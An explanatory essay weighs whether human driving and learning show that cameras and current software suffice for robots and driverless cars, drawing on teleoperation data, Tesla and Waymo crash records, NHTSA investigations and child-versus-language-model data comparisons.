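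Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in the LessWrong discussion *Are robotics bottlenecked on hardware or software?* that robots need only the right software to become widespread. Teleoperated robots can already fold sheets, move boxes and get around a cluttered room, and they aren't very expensive compared with human salaries. If a cheap algorithm could operate such a robot exactly as well as a normal person could, with the same sensors, common sense and hours of practice, he thinks that making robots would immediately become hugely profitable and that there would be billions of them within a few years.

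Others in the discussion answered that affordable robots are fragile, slow and rigid, and that people remain cheaper for many jobs. These objections mostly apply to the forecast of billions of robots. If a person can fold a sheet by controlling the robot, the robot's hardware can fold a sheet, even if it costs too much or breaks down every week. Byrnes also imagines an algorithm that learns as quickly as a person does, which is more than step 4 requires. A program that needed a thousand times as much practice would still show the hardware was good enough.

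The data processing inequality explains why success in this test is strong evidence. The operator sees the machine's readings only after a computer has compressed them, sent them over a network and put them on a screen, so

I(world; operator's action) ≤ I(world; screen) ≤ I(world; machine's reading)

An operator who succeeds despite these losses shows that the original readings were good enough. A program on board the machine would receive those readings undamaged and without the delay. An operator's failure is weaker evidence that the readings were inadequate, because information may have been lost between the sensor and the screen.

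### Remote driving in practice

Vay, a Berlin company, has used remote drivers to deliver rental cars in Las Vegas since January 2024. The customer drives the trip, and a remote driver then takes the car to the next customer or parks it, as Vay (2023) explained before the launch. By mid-2026, customers had taken more than 100,000 trips, according to Vay's *In this edition*. Customers drove themselves on these trips, so the total is not a count of remotely driven taxi rides. Remote drivers in Las Vegas have also driven Vay's cars around the San Francisco Bay Area with no safety driver on board, according to an earlier issue of *In this edition*.

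The drivers sit at a station with a steering wheel, pedals and three screens, and they hear the traffic through headphones. Vay says the car is designed to stop by itself if the network fails.

The most detailed data come from training. In *Learning from Disengagements* (2025), Hans, who works for Vay, and Adamy studied 25 trainees who together drove 14,292 kilometres on public roads in Las Vegas with a safety driver in the car. The safety drivers had to step in 183 times because of a trainee's mistake, or about once every 78 kilometres. The rate fell steeply over each trainee's first 400 kilometres and then levelled off. All the trainees had held a driving licence for at least two years, so they already knew how to drive and were learning to do it through screens.

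Late braking can look like a problem with the cameras when the driver's difficulty is in controlling the car. In about a fifth of the interventions, the trainee had braked too late for a sign or a traffic light. Most of these cases involved trainees with under 200 kilometres of remote experience. In 93% of those, the trainee had noticed the sign or light and called it out but hadn't braked adequately, so the cameras had delivered the information. Hans and Adamy suggest that the trainees were struggling without the usual physical feedback from the car, some of which the station replaces with figures on a screen.

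*D38.2 Results of GoA1 remote controlled stabling* (Europe's Rail, 2026) found that remote train drivers quickly learned to accelerate and brake, but that stopping at an exact point was harder while the system was unfamiliar, so they drove more defensively.

Vay's record is good evidence for step 3 in the conditions it covers. The training drives took place in daylight, without rain, snow or ice, on streets with speed limits of up to 35 miles per hour, and the average speed was only about 22 kilometres per hour. Vay had also added cameras to its cars. The drives don't show that different cameras would be good enough, or that Vay's cameras would be good enough at night or in low sun.

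### Crashes under remote operators

Tesla's robotaxis are less favorable examples. Tesla lets its remote operators drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, an investigation of seven companies by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Tesla has reported five crashes that happened while a remote operator was driving. *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* (Alvarez, 2026) reproduces Tesla's accounts of the first two. *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (Electrek, 2026) covers the third, and *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows* (Lambert, 2026) covers the last two.

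| Date | City | What the car hit | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Austin | A metal fence, after climbing a kerb | 8 mph |
| January 2026 | Austin | A construction barricade | 9 mph |
| May 2026 | Houston | A hidden tree stump on a grassy slope | 2 mph |
| August 2026 | Dallas | A parked SUV | 0.4 mph |
| August 2026 | Austin | A dumpster in an alley | 1 mph |

The count was still five out of 43 robotaxi crash reports from Tesla in late November 2026, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter article critical of the company.

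Lambert stresses that every remote takeover in the crash reports ended in a collision, but this would be true however good the operators were, because companies don't file crash reports for takeovers that go well. Tesla doesn't disclose how often its operators take over, so nobody outside the company can work out how often takeovers end in a crash. Motorhead adds that none of more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox, another robotaxi company, describes a remote operator driving. But Waymo told Senator Markey that its remote staff advise the car but don't drive it, so its record can't show whether remote driving is safe.

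The operators also get unusually difficult cases. In at least four of the five crashes, the car had stopped or couldn't proceed on its own before the operator took over. A driver in the seat might also have scraped something in Dallas, where the car was wedged between a concrete mixer and the SUV, and might have hit the hidden stump in Houston. The first crash is harder to excuse, since a kerb and a fence are normally easy to see, but Tesla's brief account doesn't cover what was on the operator's screen or why the operator turned towards them.

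Remote driving has handicaps that an on-board program would not share, including delay. Among the companies that gave Markey's office an average, one-way delays were between 100 and 300 milliseconds. Tesla gave no figure. The office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time a car moves 1.3 metres at 10 miles per hour and 4.7 metres at 35. At the 0.4 miles per hour of the Dallas crash it moves only 5 centimetres, which matters only in a very tight gap. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) reviews research finding that operators cope better with a small, steady delay than with one that keeps changing.

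Operators also have a narrow view and can't feel the car move. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (Hans and Adamy, 2025) adds that size is hard to judge on a screen and that unnatural camera angles can distort a driver's sense of space. Some of these problems come from the display. *Revisiting Direct Control* (2026) describes a field test with full-size vehicles that compared ways of presenting sensor data to remote drivers, including a bird's-eye view. If an operator fails with one display and succeeds with another, the car's sensors were good enough both times.

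The missing feel of the car is a different problem, because a program might need that feedback too. Cars can measure their own acceleration and wheel slip, so an on-board program could use these measurements even if the operator's station doesn't pass them on. Many robot hands, however, have little sense of touch, so the operator's difficulty may be a real limit of the machine.

A failed teleoperation shows only that one person, with a certain amount of practice, couldn't do the task through that link and that display. To find out whether the cameras were at fault, investigators could remove the delay by showing people the recorded images afterwards and asking whether there was a lorry in the road. If viewers spotted it easily, the cameras weren't the problem. If nobody could find it even in a still frame, that would be much better evidence against the camera than the crash was. It still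 wouldn't be proof, because the camera might pick up differences in brightness that a program could use but a person couldn't see on a screen. To rule out every program, investigators would have to show that the camera's readings were the same with or without the lorry.

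## Self-driving cars as a test

Two companies now run taxis in American cities with nobody in the driver's seat. Waymo's cars have lidar, radar and cameras, while Tesla's have only cameras. Their records are the closest thing to a test of the heuristic on a task most adults can do.

### Cameras first, then lasers

The first self-driving cars on European highways also relied on cameras. Miller recounts that Ernst Dickmanns's two Mercedes sedans reached 130 kilometres per hour in 1994 and could overtake. In 1995 his team took on a 1,600-kilometre trip on open roads, with the computer driving 95% of the time. The system did worst when something changed suddenly. It estimated distance by comparing an object's size and position in successive frames. When another car cut in ahead, it therefore needed several frames to work out how far away that car was, while travelling up to 3.6 metres every tenth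 of a second.

In 2004 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, offered $1 million to any team whose driverless vehicle could complete a 142-mile desert course. Carnegie Mellon University's Sandstorm went furthest, covering 7.4 miles before it got stuck on a rock. A year later five vehicles finished a 132-mile course. Stanford University's Stanley won in just under seven hours, using five laser scanners, a colour camera and two radar antennas. Miller credits sensor fusion, which combines data from several kinds of sensor into one picture of the surroundings. Sandstorm had also carried cameras, lidar and radar, so the difference was mostly in how well the software combined their data. A forecast based on the 2004 race would have been much too pessimistic.

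In 2007 Carnegie Mellon's car Boss won a race through a mock city. It had 11 lidars, four radars and several cameras, and its sensors cost more than $250,000. Google started a project in 2009 under Sebastian Thrun, who had led the Stanley team. It used a similar mix of sensors along with detailed maps, and became Waymo in 2016. By then nearly everyone in the industry thought a self-driving car needed several kinds of sensor.

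### Autonomy Day

Tesla rejected this view at its Autonomy Day event on 22 April 2019. Musk called lidar "a fool's errand" and said that anyone relying on it was doomed. Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's senior director of AI, pointed out that the audience had driven there using vision and their own neural networks: "You were not shooting lasers out of your eyes". He added that people had designed roads, signs and traffic lights for human eyes, so the information a driver needs is visible. He considered lidar a shortcut that gave a false sense of progress and would become a crutch.

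The remark about the audience is the plainest use of the heuristic. It supports the claim that camera-only driving is possible, provided that cameras can do what eyes do. The point about signs and traffic lights shows that a car needs cameras, which Waymo's cars also have, but it doesn't show that adding lidar is a mistake. Calling lidar a crutch is a claim about engineering strategy: a team with lidar will put off the hard problem of vision and get stuck. Human driving can't support that claim, because human drivers never had the option of using lidar.

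Tesla also had a commercial reason to rely on cameras. Miller estimates that in 2019 the sensors and computers on a Waymo car may have cost more than $100,000, compared with perhaps $2,000 for Tesla's equipment. Tesla expected cheaper cars to sell in larger numbers and send back more driving data. It also had better grounds for relying on cameras than Dickmanns had, because neural networks had become good at recognising cars and pedestrians after 2012.

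Musk then predicted that by the middle of 2020 Tesla would have more than a million cars on the road that were "feature complete" and had full self-driving hardware. This did not happen in 2020, and in the early 2020s he kept making similar predictions for the end of each year. In early 2024 Tesla added the word "Supervised" to the name of its Full Self-Driving software (FSD), which requires a person to watch the road and be ready to take over. Musk has acknowledged that cars with an older Tesla computer, Hardware 3, may not be able to drive unsupervised, and Tesla has promised free upgrades to owners who bought the software.

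Karpathy's argument concerned only what is possible, so it gave no reason to expect 2020 rather than 2030.

### Nine crashes in poor visibility

Tesla's cars used radar as well as cameras until mid-2021, when the company began to drop the radar, according to *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. At the same time, Tesla introduced a "degradation detection system", software that should recognise when the cameras' view is poor and warn the driver. In March 2026 NHTSA still described FSD as relying only on cameras to detect what is on the road ahead.

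NHTSA began investigating Tesla's FSD in October 2024, after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of them killed a pedestrian in Rimrock, Arizona, in November 2023. By March 2026 NHTSA had identified nine crashes, with one death in total. In the crashes it reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, or warned the driver only immediately before impact. In the crashes NHTSA learned of from Tesla's answers, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA believes gaps in Tesla's data may have led the company to under-report such crashes.

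On 18 March 2026 NHTSA closed this first stage and upgraded the case to an engineering analysis. KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes* describes this as a required step before the agency can seek a recall. The investigation began with about 2.4 million vehicles and now covers 3,203,754, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*.

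Tesla started work on an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. NHTSA, relying on Tesla's own analysis, wrote that the update "may have affected 3 of the 9" crashes if it had been installed at the time. In April 2025 Tesla announced a capability called direct photon counting, which it said eliminated the problem of glare. Almost a year later NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released it or to which cars.

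NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests in a letter of 2 July 2026, *Information Request ID EA26002-01*. It asked for the speed of each car at impact, for video, and for the distances at which FSD can detect objects in fog, smoke and glare. It asked why a 2024 update had changed a warning of impaired vision from red to yellow and removed the chime. It also asked for everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of cameras. Another request concerned Tesla's public statements. For example, when someone posted that FSD struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight, Musk replied that it "can operate in all conditions", and NHTSA asked whether this was accurate.

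Tesla's answers were due by 12 August. The investigation was still in progress in October 2026, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026).

### Would an attentive driver have avoided them?

FSD requires a person in the driver's seat, and in these nine cases that person did not prevent the crash. Ordinary human drivers might still have avoided these crashes, because supervising a car is a different task from driving it. NHTSA thinks the people supervising may not have known that the conditions had impaired FSD, or that they themselves were responsible for stepping in. Some supervisors may not be watching at all. On 13 October 2026 a Tesla drove through a freeway closure in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car. Digital Trends reports that the driver told investigators he had been asleep with FSD engaged, though investigators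 have not confirmed that FSD was on.

An attentive person driving by hand would probably have avoided most of the nine crashes. People notice glare or fog as soon as it affects them, and careful drivers slow down until they can stop within the distance they can see. According to NHTSA, FSD's main fault was failing to detect that its view was impaired.

The evidence is incomplete, however. NHTSA's public documents don't give the speeds or include the videos. Human drivers also run into the backs of other cars in fog and dust, and comparing FSD's crash rate with theirs would require knowing how many miles FSD drove in such conditions. NHTSA asked Tesla only for total mileage by month and driving mode.

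It is also unclear how much the cameras contributed. If a software update might have changed three of the crashes, the images in those cases probably contained enough information to show that something was wrong. In the other six, the images may have lacked that information, or a better program might have found it. Photon counting, if it means giving the network the sensor's raw readings instead of a processed picture, could recover detail that the processing removed, but not detail that the sensor never recorded.

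### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla launched a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each with a human safety monitor on board. It reported 14 crashes in the first eight months, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). DSHR's Blog (2026) quotes an estimate that the cars' crash rate was about three times that of human drivers, even with the monitors. Such estimates are rough because companies have to report any physical contact between an automated car and another vehicle, a person or property, while people often don't report a scraped bumper to anyone.

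Musk said in October 2025 that the monitors would be gone by the end of the year. Tesla counts its driverless miles from 22 January 2026, so the first cars were only about three weeks later than he forecast. Driverless mileage stayed small until the summer, when Tesla removed the monitors from most of its cars outside the San Francisco Bay Area.

| Date in 2026 | Total miles announced by Tesla |
|---|---|
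| Late July | 380,000 |
| 3 September | 1 million |
| 18 October | 3.11 million |
| 25 October | 3.64 million |
| 2 December | 10 million "autonomous" miles |

The July figure comes from Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* and the September figure from Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026). Both October figures come from Tesla's safety report, which Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026) describes in detail. The four figures are consistent if the fleet grew very quickly. Tesla's cars drove about 100,000 driverless miles a week in August, 330,000 a week from early September to mid-October, and 530,000 the following week. Nearly 90% of the 3.11 million miles came after the July announcement.

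The December figure may not count the same kind of miles. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Tesla didn't make clear whether it includes supervised miles. If all ten million were driverless, the cars would have averaged nearly 1.2 million miles a week since late October, more than twice their earlier rate.

Over the 3.11 million miles, Tesla reported no injuries, no airbag deployments and no collisions with pedestrians or cyclists. It estimated that human drivers would have caused 9.1 collisions with injuries over the same distance. But Tesla counted an injury only if the robotaxi made the first contact. It mentions one crash it left out, in which another vehicle knocked an SUV into a robotaxi waiting at a stop sign and someone went to hospital. Leaving it out is reasonable when judging how well the robotaxi drove, but it makes Tesla's count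 of zero injuries hard to compare with figures that include every injury crash.

The conditions were also fairly easy. About two-thirds of the miles were in Austin and the rest in five other cities in Texas and Florida. The cars drove 862,000 miles at night but only 113,000 in rain. None of the 43 crashes in Tesla's robotaxi filings happened on a highway, and the median speed before impact was 1 mile per hour, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026).

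On 3 September 2026, Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in the Cybercab, a car without a permanent steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit of how Tesla had certified that the car met federal safety standards (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). AutoGuide found eight Cybercab crashes in the federal data. Four involved cars in the Austin robotaxi service. These occurred at 5 miles per hour or less and caused no injuries. In one, a Cybercab with a safety monitor on board drove into a large, water-filled pothole. The other four crashes involved test cars with human drivers, and two of those caused minor injuries.

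In October NHTSA also began evaluating a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis drive too fast past schools (NHTSA, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026). The petition cites three videos and no crashes. By early December the fleet had more than 1,300 vehicles, according to Kothari.

### Waymo's record

Waymo opened its driverless service to the general public in October 2020. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas and were adding about 50 million miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Over the full distance, Waymo's cars had about 182 injury crashes, while human drivers would have had about 1,023. Crashes with serious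 or fatal injuries were 95% less common. The difference was greatest at intersections, where Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles and human drivers would have had about 404.

Waymo calculated these figures itself, and the human rate is partly an estimate. The company starts from police reports and applies a 32% correction for unreported injury crashes, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026). Without that correction, Waymo's rate would still be about three-quarters lower than the human one. The comparison leaves out freeways, covers places where it rarely snows, and doesn't fully adjust for the time of day, according to Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* (2026).

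Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that Waymo compares new cars with expensive sensors to the average human driver, who may be distracted or driving an old car. They think Waymo's lower accident rate mainly demonstrates the value of automatic emergency braking. This matters for the heuristic because "as reliably as humans do" could mean as reliably as the average driver or as a sober, attentive one in a modern car. Waymo has clearly passed the lower standard on city streets. Its accident rate is so much lower that it has probably passed the higher standard too, but its published comparison doesn't test that.

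An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that US car insurers fund, supports the main result. It examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, as TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports. Injury crashes were 81% less common for Waymo. In Austin, however, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

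Waymo counts every injury crash involving its cars, whoever was at fault. At its rate, a fleet would have about two such crashes in 3.11 million miles. Tesla had at least one over that distance, counted the same way, so its record so far is consistent with its cars being as safe as Waymo's or considerably less safe.

### Closed lanes and hand signals

Waymo has had more trouble on freeways. In June 2026 it recalled nearly 3,900 cars after 13 incidents in April and May in which its cars drove into construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. The problem came back, with eight incidents involving closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. In one, a car briefly used the shoulder to try to get around police who were holding back traffic.

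California then barred Waymo from its freeways, and the company halted freeway driving across the country. On 19 November it filed two recalls, which cover 4,488 vehicles according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026). One was for the closed lanes, a problem that had caused no collisions or injuries and that Waymo did not yet have a fix for. The other concerned police officers who direct traffic by hand. In May a Waymo car had stopped when an officer signalled it to. Passing traffic then hid the officer, the intersection looked clear, and the car moved forward and collided with another vehicle. Waymo finished installing a fix for this second problem in early November.

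NHTSA is also investigating nearly 3,000 Waymo cars for passing stopped school buses, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Most of those violations happened after the company released an update to prevent them.

Better sensors would probably not have prevented most of these failures. The car in the May crash had detected the officer and interpreted the signal correctly, but it stopped treating the instruction as in force once the officer was out of view. A human driver would know that the officer was still standing there. According to the June recall notice, the construction-zone incidents happened because the software failed to recognise the zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Musk warned in 2019 that cars with detailed maps would fail when the road changed. Construction zones are changes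 of that kind, but the notice doesn't list the maps as a cause.

A self-driving car can have far fewer injury crashes than people and still fail at things a new driver can do. Human ability shows that these tasks are possible too, but not which of them will take longest to achieve. Few people in 2007 would have guessed that staying out of a coned-off lane would still be a problem after 271 million miles.

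### Dolgov's ceiling

Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, partly accepts the heuristic. In an August 2026 talk reported by Carscoops, he agreed that humans can drive with just their eyes. He said that cameras alone would be "a very reasonable way to go" for a company that wanted only to roughly match human performance or build a driver-assistance product. But Waymo aims for "strongly superhuman performance", and he thinks that weak sensing makes safety level off "way too early" for that goal.

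To illustrate his point, suppose a camera-only car has s + f injury crashes per million miles, where s is the rate of crashes in which the cameras gave no usable sign of the hazard and f is the rate of those that a better program would have avoided. Better training can reduce f towards zero but does not change s. If s were 1, the car could eventually do much better than the human rate of 3.77, but it could never reach Waymo's 0.67.

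Extra sensors reduce s because a hazard goes undetected only if every sensor misses it. If cameras missed one hazard in a thousand and lidar independently missed one in a thousand, both would miss only one in a million. Real failures are not fully independent. In the 2005 desert race, dust could obscure both Stanley's camera and its lidar, so that only the radar could detect metal obstacles. Dolgov gave a more favourable example from a dust storm in Phoenix, where Waymo's lidar could identify a pedestrian when the cameras could barely see anything.

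He also described progress as a ladder of nines. Going from 99% reliability to 99.9% cuts failures from one in a hundred to one in a thousand, and he estimates that each such step takes about ten times as much work as the one before. On this view, a camera-only car could look nearly finished in a demonstration while most of the work remained.

It is hard to dispute that a ceiling exists, since no program can use information that the sensors never recorded, but it is unclear how low the ceiling is. Better cameras would raise it. Slowing down whenever the view is poor would too, though that would make journeys longer. Dolgov gave examples rather than a measured value of s, and he runs a company that has invested heavily in lidar. Carscoops also reports that he said camera-only systems reach their ceiling long before they are safe enough to operate with nobody behind the wheel. Tesla had been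 operating cars with nobody behind the wheel for about seven months when he spoke, although they had covered only a few hundred thousand miles by late July.

### Tesla's answer

Musk has replied mostly with comparisons that don't address the ceiling. In October 2026 he declared victory after Tesla's robotaxis drove more miles than Waymo's in Austin for one week. Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, points out that Waymo was still driving seven times as many miles a week nationally. Neither comparison shows which service is safer, because weekly mileage measures only a service's size.

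The same month, Musk called Waymo's cars "pet destroyers" because they had hit animals, and he promoted a Tesla update for detecting animals at night (Price, 2026, *Elon Musk calls Waymo cars ‘pet destroyers’*). The collisions show that lidar doesn't prevent every collision. But Musk also conceded, according to Dagens PS's *Teslas robottaxi under lupp*, that Tesla's cameras have particular difficulty with small animals on dark roads, which is the kind of weakness Dolgov has in mind.

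Musk's older claim, that a computer with eight cameras should drive dramatically better than a person, is a better argument for Tesla. Unlike a computer, human drivers can be drunk, sleepy or distracted. If most human crashes come from those causes and few from the limits of eyesight, then a car with roughly human vision and constant attention could be several times safer than people. In the model above, s would be small. Whether it is small enough depends on how often glare, darkness and fog hide something that matters, and on whether the car slows down when they do. The nine crashes suggest that FSD, at least in the versions involved, often didn't recognise such conditions in time.

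### Possible, easier or good enough

People arguing about Tesla tend to mix up three questions: whether camera-only driving is possible, whether it is the easier way to build a driverless car, and whether matching human drivers is good enough.

Camera-only driving is possible, at least on city streets at modest speeds. Tesla's cars have driven more than three million miles with nobody on board to take over, though remote staff can help when a car gets stuck. Tesla has not yet shown that its driverless cars can handle freeways, heavy fog or low sun as reliably as people do. Someone who accepts the heuristic would expect them to do so eventually if the cameras are good enough. Dolgov seems to accept this for roughly human performance.

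The record so far favours lidar as the easier route. Waymo offered driverless rides to the public more than five years before Tesla removed its first safety monitors, and its cars still drive several times as far each week. But Waymo also started earlier, as a Google project in 2009, and took about eleven years to offer those rides. Tesla took a little over nine years to remove its first monitors, counting from 2016, when it began fitting its cars with cameras and computers meant for self-driving. Tesla also benefited from newer neural networks for much of that time, so these times don't settle which approach is harder.

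Waymo argues that a company can't easily reach full autonomy by improving a driver-assistance system, and calls that path a "false summit" (Lambert 2026, *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*). Tesla's driverless service is evidence that the path can produce driverless cars, though more slowly than Musk promised. Musk's cost argument against lidar has weakened, since lidar is now standard on most Chinese electric cars, according to DSHR's Blog. Cameras might still be the faster way to build a very large fleet. Tesla announced ten million autonomous miles about 18 months after its first robotaxi rides, while Waymo's first ten million took ten years, according to Kothari. The two totals may not cover the same kinds of miles, however.

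Human driving was never good evidence that doing without lidar is the easiest approach for engineers, who have other tools. People drive without lidar because they don't have any, just as they did accounts by hand before there were calculators.

Regulators have not treated a good average safety record as sufficient. California barred Waymo from freeways over incidents in which nobody was hurt, while the company's injury rate on city streets was 82% below the human rate. NHTSA is treating FSD's failures in glare and fog as a possible defect, regardless of its overall crash rate. A driverless car apparently has to do better than people on average and also avoid mistakes that people rarely make. The more this standard exceeds human performance, the less a human driver's success with two eyes can show about whether cameras are enough to meet it.

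## How much training data the comparison leaves out

A teenager can learn to drive in a few months, while Waymo's cars were still entering closed lanes after 271 million miles. This comparison leaves out most of what the teenager has learned, which came before the first driving lesson. Step 1 lists a driver's senses, limbs and brain, but a newborn has all of these and can't drive. The objection is that the heuristic relies on what trained humans can do without counting their training.

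The objection doesn't affect step 4, since some program could match a trained driver however much experience the driver needed. It matters for step 5, because engineers have to find that program by training on data. How much data they need depends on sample efficiency. A more sample-efficient learner needs less data or practice to reach a given level of skill.

### Fifty hours or ninety thousand

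A learner might practise for 50 hours before taking a driving test. But by the age of 16, someone who is awake for 16 hours a day has already spent about 90,000 hours seeing and moving, and has learned to judge distances, recognise a bicycle from behind and guess what a dog near a road might do. Driving lessons then teach them to use the pedals and mirrors and follow the traffic rules. The human brain has also evolved to be good at learning such things.

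| Experience | Hours |
|---|---|
| A learner's driving practice | 50 |
| Waking life up to age 16 | about 90,000 |
| One day of driving by 3.2 million Teslas, at an hour each | 3.2 million |
| Waymo's driverless miles to June 2026, at 20 miles per hour | 13.6 million |

The Tesla count is the number of vehicles in NHTSA's investigation of FSD. Waymo's fleet has about 270,000 times as much driving experience as the learner, but its driving hours are only about 150 times the learner's waking hours since birth. Humans' advantage in sample efficiency is therefore large if childhood counts as training data, and much larger if it doesn't.

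Neither fleet total measures how much data the cars were trained on. Waymo's cars could already drive when they covered those miles, and most of a day's driving by three million Teslas is too uneventful to be worth keeping. IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving* gives a closer figure for Tesla from 2021, when Karpathy said the company had trained its vision system on more than 1.5 petabytes (1.5 million gigabytes) of video. By a common estimate, each human eye sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. In 90,000 hours, two eyes would send about 0.8 petabytes, so Tesla's video in 2021 was only about twice what a teenager's eyes had sent the brain.

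Some parts of driving can be learned without years of childhood experience. NVIDIA's steering network, for example, needed less than a hundred hours of recorded driving. Childhood experience probably matters more for anticipating that a child may follow a ball into the road.

### Words heard and words read

The gap is wider for language. Children hear between 100,000 and a million words a month, and at most 30 to 40 million by the age of three, according to Frank's *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026). Even openly available language models commonly train on trillions of words. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) puts a child's total at about 100 million words by the age of 13, so a model trained on one trillion words has received 10,000 times as many.

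Since 2023, researchers have competed in the BabyLM Challenge to train language models on a number of words closer to what a child hears. The larger English track allows 100 million words and the smaller one 10 million. A common test, BLiMP, consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail. A model gets a pair right if it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence, so guessing scores 50%.

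*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reviews the results. The best model scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after training on 100 million, while individual people score close to 90%. Small models do much worse on the constructions that linguists consider hardest to learn from examples. One trained on 10 million words scored 65% on a test of these, and models of its type were barely above chance at forming questions, even when trained on more words. Children master such grammar by about age five, after hearing roughly 50 million words.

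The grammar scores also suggest that models don't need trillions of words to learn most grammar. *Reading Without a Reader* reports that Pythia-410m scored 80.5% on BLiMP after training on about 230 billion words. The best BabyLM model did as well with 10 million. The comparison is rough, because the two models had different designs and Pythia may have come close to its final score much earlier in training. Still, a better training method can apparently greatly reduce the amount of text a model needs.

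Knowledge of the world seems to require much more data than grammar does. *Baby Scale* (2026) describes models trained on transcripts of what individual children heard. As the amount of text grew, the models improved acceptably on grammar, but they improved less on meaning and world knowledge than models trained on artificial text. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares ten leading entries in the 10-million-word track of the 2026 BabyLM competition. They scored between 36% and 41% on questions about everyday physical actions, where guessing would score 37.5%.

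Small models also lack large models' ability to learn a new task from a few examples in the prompt. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the challenge's training data was too limited for this ability to develop reliably. It cites research in which the internal mechanism the ability needs appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). A large model that picks up a task from three examples is in some ways like the teenager with 50 hours of practice, in that both learn quickly because they have already learned a great deal.

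### Children speed up

Frank's study measured how children's learning changes as they grow, using parents' reports of which words 1,841 children could say in English, Norwegian or Japanese. In his model, the odds that a child says a given word are proportional to t^κ, where t is the child's age. If every hour of listening counted equally, κ would be 1 and the odds would double when the child's age doubled. Frank's estimates of κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3, which means that doubling the age multiplies the odds by at least 1,500.

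A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may repeat "ibex" after hearing it a handful of times at the zoo. He then trained language models on up to 24 million words of speech to children. The models showed no such speed-up, and their values of κ stayed around 1.

Older children may learn faster because their memory and processing speed have matured, or because they use words they know to work out new ones. Frank's study can't separate these causes. If knowing more words matters most, engineers might be able to reproduce the effect in machines without imitating brain development.

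### What counts as data

Machines seem extremely inefficient when their training data is compared with children's by word count. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) warns that comparing human and model "tokens" may mislead, because people hear language in a rich setting and models get only the text.

The comparison reverses when the data is counted in bytes. Ten trillion words of text take up about 60 terabytes, at six bytes a word. At an estimated 10 million bits a second for each eye, a five-year-old who is awake 12 hours a day has received about 200 terabytes through the eyes alone, and touch would add to that total. Much of the visual data is repetitive, since a kitchen wall looks the same from one second to the next. A sentence may teach more about the world than an hour of looking at that wall, but it may also teach less than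 a minute of handling objects. There is no agreed way to convert between text and sensory data that accounts for how much each teaches.

Experiments with real recordings have a different problem, which is too little data. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) pools transcripts from many children's head-mounted cameras and still has only 4.67 million words, while one child may hear tens of millions. If a model trained on these transcripts scores poorly, the shortage of words may be part of the reason.

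Other comparisons favour the machine. The BabyLM rules now allow a model to read its text up to ten times, which comes to a billion words in the larger track. The organisers originally defended rereading by arguing that people return to their memories. Bazin and colleagues object that the organisers did not justify this idea, which assumes a good deal about how children learn grammar.

The structure people are born with is even harder to quantify. One could count evolution as hundreds of millions of years of training, or count only the information the genome can carry, which is far less. Neural networks also inherit structure, because engineers choose their designs after decades of trial and error.

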